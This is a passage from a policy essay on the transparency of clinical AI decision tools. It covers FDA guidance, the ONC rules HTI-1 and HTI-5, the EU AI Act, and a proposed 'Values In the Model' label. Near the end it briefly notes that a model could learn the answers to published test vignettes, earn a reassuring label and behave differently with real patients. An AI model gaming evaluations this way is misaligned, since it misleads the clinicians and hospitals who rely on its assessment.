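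The policy on single recommendations is more troubling. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". Whether only one option is appropriate often depends on value judgments. For the patient near the cut-off, a developer who gives a bleed a weight of 1.5 might decide that only treatment is appropriate, while one who gives it a weight of 3 might decide that only withholding treatment is. Each could then show the physician a single option.

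One of FDA's examples is software that assigns patients with chronic low back pain to either conservative management or referral to a spine surgeon. Some patients' symptoms clearly call for one or the other, but many others could reasonably choose either, depending on how much pain they can tolerate and how they feel about the risks of surgery. A tool that gives these patients only one option makes the choice for them, although a physician still has to review the recommendation.

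In another, more encouraging example, FDA accepts patient preferences as an input to software that draws up a treatment plan for cognitive impairment. But FDA does not explain how the software should show the effect of those preferences on the plan.

FDA reasons that a professional making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. It also notes that time pressure increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. The 2022 guidance counted urgency against a tool under both the third and fourth conditions. The 2026 guidance no longer mentions urgency in explaining the third condition, but tools for urgent decisions still fail the fourth.

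Software that detects sepsis and sounds an alarm is therefore a device, while software that reads daily blood results and suggests several intravenous fluids can be exempt. The AI Clinician would almost certainly be a device, because its recommendations are specific and urgent. FDA would then examine its safety and effectiveness, but that review alone would not let the physician at the bedside see the reward function.

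### Information about predictive tools in health records

A separate US rule has applied to software in electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies record systems, and hospitals need certified systems to join certain Medicare programmes. According to Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), 99% of US hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having a certified system in 2024.

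HTI-1, a rule ONC published in 2024, covers predictive tools. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes these as tools that learn relationships from training data and produce a prediction, recommendation or similar output. Developers don't have to include such tools in a certified system, but those who do must give users enough information to judge whether the tools are fair, valid, effective and safe.

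Since January 2025, this information has consisted of 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what they cover:

- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and patients, and its known risks and limits
- the data it learned from
- how developers validated it and how well it performs
- how they will maintain and monitor it

HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that the descriptions must be in plain language and may appear on the screen or through a link.

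If the invented anticoagulant tool had learned from hospital records, a physician could use this information to check whether those records included patients like hers. She would not find the weight of 1.5, because none of these categories covers value weights or the cut-off. The funding source could be an indirect clue. In the back pain example that Goldberg and colleagues describe, a physician who saw that an insurer had paid for the software might wonder whether money had partly influenced its advice to wait. But she couldn't tell from the funding source how much the payment had affected the recommendation.

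Most physicians will soon lose even this information. In December 2025, ONC proposed removing the requirement, along with many others. It published the final version, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) (HTI-5), on 28 October 2026. ONC dropped many of its other proposed cuts after public comments, but National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* confirms that the rule removes the source attributes and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. These changes take effect on 28 December 2026, so the HTI-1 duties formally apply until then.

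ONC based its decision partly on reports from developers that most clinical users did not engage with the information. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* notes that ONC had earlier cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. The developers' reports are plausible, because doctors who decide as quickly as those in the sepsis experiment have no time to study 31 attributes. But the developers also bore the cost of the rule.

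Low use by clinicians doesn't show that the information was useless, because a hospital committee choosing software might need it only once. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association, whose members buy these systems, asked ONC to keep the decision support requirements as they were. The California Attorney General (2026) wrote to ONC about the proposal and compared the attributes to a nutrition label.

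Hospitals can still use their contracts to demand the information, and could go further than HTI-1 by asking for cut-offs and value weights. A large hospital group may have enough bargaining power to get them, but a small rural hospital probably won't, and its physicians would depend on whatever the developer chose to publish.

### The EU's AI Act and medical device law

The EU has no comparable exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can check. Under its Medical Device Regulation, an independent body must normally assess software that provides information for treatment decisions before it goes on sale. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, classes AI systems as high-risk if they are medical devices that need such an assessment. Most AI tools that recommend treatments will therefore fall under both laws, though developers may combine the documentation.

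Article 13 of the AI Act requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight measures. Where appropriate, they must also describe how well the system performs for particular groups and what data it needs.

Article 13 resembles HTI-1 and has a similar gap. It doesn't list cut-offs or value weights among the required disclosures, though a physician arguably needs to know the cut-off to interpret the word "treat" correctly. Accuracy figures give a partial clue. A tool that catches 95% of infections but wrongly flags 40% of healthy patients probably reflects a choice to tolerate false alarms, but these figures alone don't show how much worse the developers considered a missed infection than a false alarm. The instructions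 also go to the "deployer", usually the hospital, so an individual physician may never read them.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, and disregard or override it. This protects the physician's ability to reject the anticoagulant recommendation but doesn't give her a reason to. Unless she can see that the patient is close to the point where the advice would change, she may not realise that she should ask about the patient's preferences.

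Medical device law requires manufacturers to show that a device's risks are acceptable when weighed against its benefits to patients, which is itself a value judgement. They make this argument for the device as a whole, and mainly to the body that assesses it. A tool could pass because it helps patients on average, without the physician learning how it weighs the risk of a stroke against the risk of a bleed for a particular patient.

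The AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including emergency patient triage. The duties could change again before they take effect, because the European Commission proposed a revision of medical device law in December 2025 that would change how the AI Act applies to devices.

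Patients may have some right to an explanation too. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) describes a duty on those who use high-risk systems to give affected people clear and meaningful explanations. Article 86 creates this right but limits it to the uses listed in Annex III. It could therefore help a patient triaged by software in an emergency department, but not one who received a treatment recommendation from an ordinary medical device.

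EU data protection law offers another route, but its safeguards apply to fully automated decisions. As Ankolekar points out, a clinician normally makes the final decision, so the human oversight meant to protect patients can also weaken their claim to an explanation. Neither law specifies what a meaningful explanation has to contain.

Ankolekar suggests that a useful explanation would cover the recommendation, the system's confidence, its main limitations and the alternatives. That would help a patient considering an anticoagulant learn that she could decline it, but it wouldn't show her how the tool had weighed the risk of clots against the risk of bleeding.

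### The "Values In the Model" label

Goldberg and colleagues have proposed a label that addresses this gap directly. Their "Values In the Model" (VIM) label would show how an AI system behaves when values conflict. It would work in four steps:

1. Researchers write a large library of vignettes, short patient cases in which values conflict. In one type, the patient wants a treatment that is unlikely to succeed, while the expected benefit favours another.
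2. Patients, clinicians, insurers, ethicists and others state what they would choose.
3. The AI system answers the same cases, and researchers compare its choices with those of each group.
4. The label summarises the results, together with information from the developer about any viewpoint built into the system.

A label might show, for example, that a system tends to recommend aggressive treatment and agrees with most insurers more often than with most patients. Goldberg and colleagues don't expect training on more health records to solve the problem, because the records also reflect hospitals' incentives, time pressure and poor knowledge of what patients want.

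Their feeding-tube case shows what the label would measure. A young woman in hospital with heart complications of anorexia refuses nutritional supplements and has not eaten more over the past 24 hours, but her weight has been stable since admission. Her doctors must decide whether to place a feeding tube against her will. Among clinicians, 47% emphasised protecting her autonomy and 53% emphasised preventing imminent harm. Fourteen language models also disagreed, with answers ranging from forced feeding to respecting her refusal or waiting. Some mentioned legal liability.

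A hospital that installed one of these models would in effect adopt one side of this disagreement, probably without knowing it. A model that always chose the tube would agree with 53% of these clinicians, and one that always refused it would agree with 47%, so labeling only the first "aligned with clinicians" would be misleading. In a survey of 100 clinicians, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points, so the majority could easily be on the other side. To reveal which side a model takes, a label should show how the clinicians' answers were distributed, not just whether the model agrees with the majority.

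Clinicians' answers to the case may also reflect their medical judgement as well as their values. Two clinicians who weigh autonomy against survival in the same way might still disagree, because one thinks the patient could die within days and chooses the tube, while the other thinks death is unlikely and chooses to wait. Goldberg and colleagues' label would be much more informative if its vignettes stated the probability of death or asked for an estimate separately, which would help to distinguish differences in values from differences in medical judgement.

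### Separating payment from the patient's interests

The label would distinguish "allocative" choices, which concern resources and business models, from choices made on behalf of an individual patient. This distinction is useful because both kinds of choice can produce the same advice. For example, waiting instead of ordering a scan for back pain saves an insurer money, but it can also spare the patient needless worry over a harmless finding.

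Researchers could separate the two by varying the payment system and the patient's wishes independently. The invented figures below show how often a model might recommend a scan for otherwise identical patients.

| Instructions to the model | Patient wants a scan | Patient prefers to wait |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital earns a fee for each service | 90% | 60% |
| The hospital receives a fixed sum per patient | 70% | 20% |

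The payment system changes the share of scans by 30 percentage points (75% compared with 45%), averaged over both kinds of patient. The patient's wishes change it by 40 points (80% compared with 40%), averaged over both payment systems. A physician would learn far more from a label with these two numbers than from the word "conservative". She would see that the patient's wishes affect this model's recommendations, and that the hospital's income affects them nearly as much.

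This method works when the incentive is in the instructions. If a developer has instead trained the model to recommend more services, outsiders can't remove the training to see what difference it made. The label would then depend on the developer to disclose the training, and a company that had done this deliberately would have an obvious reason not to.

### Who would run the label

No existing organisation has all the expertise in AI, medicine and ethics that the label would require, according to the consensus statement that Basu summarises. The proposal came out of a conference in Portland, Maine, in September 2025. The hosts included Harvard Medical School and the journal *NEJM AI*, and the Harvard Medical School Center for Bioethics lists Microsoft, AWS, Palantir and Abridge among the conference's supporters. Their sponsorship doesn't show that they influenced the proposal, but a body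 that depended on similar companies for money could find it difficult to publish an unflattering label about one of their products.

Some of the research has begun in the Human Values Project, described in Harvard Medical School's *AI is Making Medical Decisions*. The project is led by Isaac Kohane, who also helped develop the label. It aims to compare language models' decisions with those of different communities, such as people in rural India and in Chinese and American cities. These comparisons could show how much a label depends on whose choices it uses as a reference. For example, a model might seem cautious compared with American clinicians but aggressive by the standards of another country.

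Regulators are unlikely to run the label soon. ONC is abolishing a simpler one, and FDA's guidance encourages openness mainly as a condition for avoiding device regulation. A voluntary scheme would appeal more to developers who expected good results. Hospitals could counter this by refusing to buy unlabelled systems, just as they could require disclosure in their contracts.

### One label for many uses

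A language model's leanings vary with the situation, and Basu concludes that a VIM label would need separate results for each specialty. His evidence is weak because, with only one case per specialty, the apparent differences between specialties could be due to the patients instead. The conclusion is still reasonable, and a label would also have to account for the model's instructions and reasoning settings.

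The number of combinations grows quickly. Ten specialties, three sets of standing instructions and two reasoning settings already require 60 profiles. With 50 vignettes per specialty, each run ten times, that comes to 30,000 answers. A computer could collect them easily, but nobody would read 60 profiles, and a single average would hide the differences between them.

A better approach would be to label each product as the hospital uses it, with its own instructions and settings. A heart clinic could then see one profile for its specialty. Each update would need a new label. The organisers would also have to replace old vignettes, because Goldberg and colleagues expect widely used ones to end up in new models' training data. A model that had learned the expected answers could receive a reassuring label but behave differently with real patients. Goldberg and colleagues also suggest logging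 what systems recommend in practice, which could reveal such a difference.

### Whether clinicians would read it

ONC's experience is discouraging for any label that sits behind a link. The cancer score experiment is also discouraging, because background information about the algorithm had no detectable effect on GPs' decisions. A VIM label would contain different information, but a doctor could ignore it just as easily.

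A label's general wording could also be hard to apply. If a label described the anticoagulant tool as "moderately interventionist", the physician still wouldn't know that the tool uses a weight of 1.5 or that its recommendation would flip at 1.67. A short message beside the recommendation might be more useful in close cases. For the feeding-tube case, the screen might read, "This system usually recommends the tube. In a survey, 47% of clinicians put the patient's autonomy first." The physician could read that in a few seconds and see that there is a decision to discuss.

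No published experiment appears to have tested a VIM label on clinicians. A trial could compare a full label behind a link, a short message in close cases, and no label, and measure whether physicians asked more patients about their priorities. Even if no physician opened the full label, it might help the committee that chooses the software, so the trial should also include hospital buyers and record whether the label changed which system they chose.
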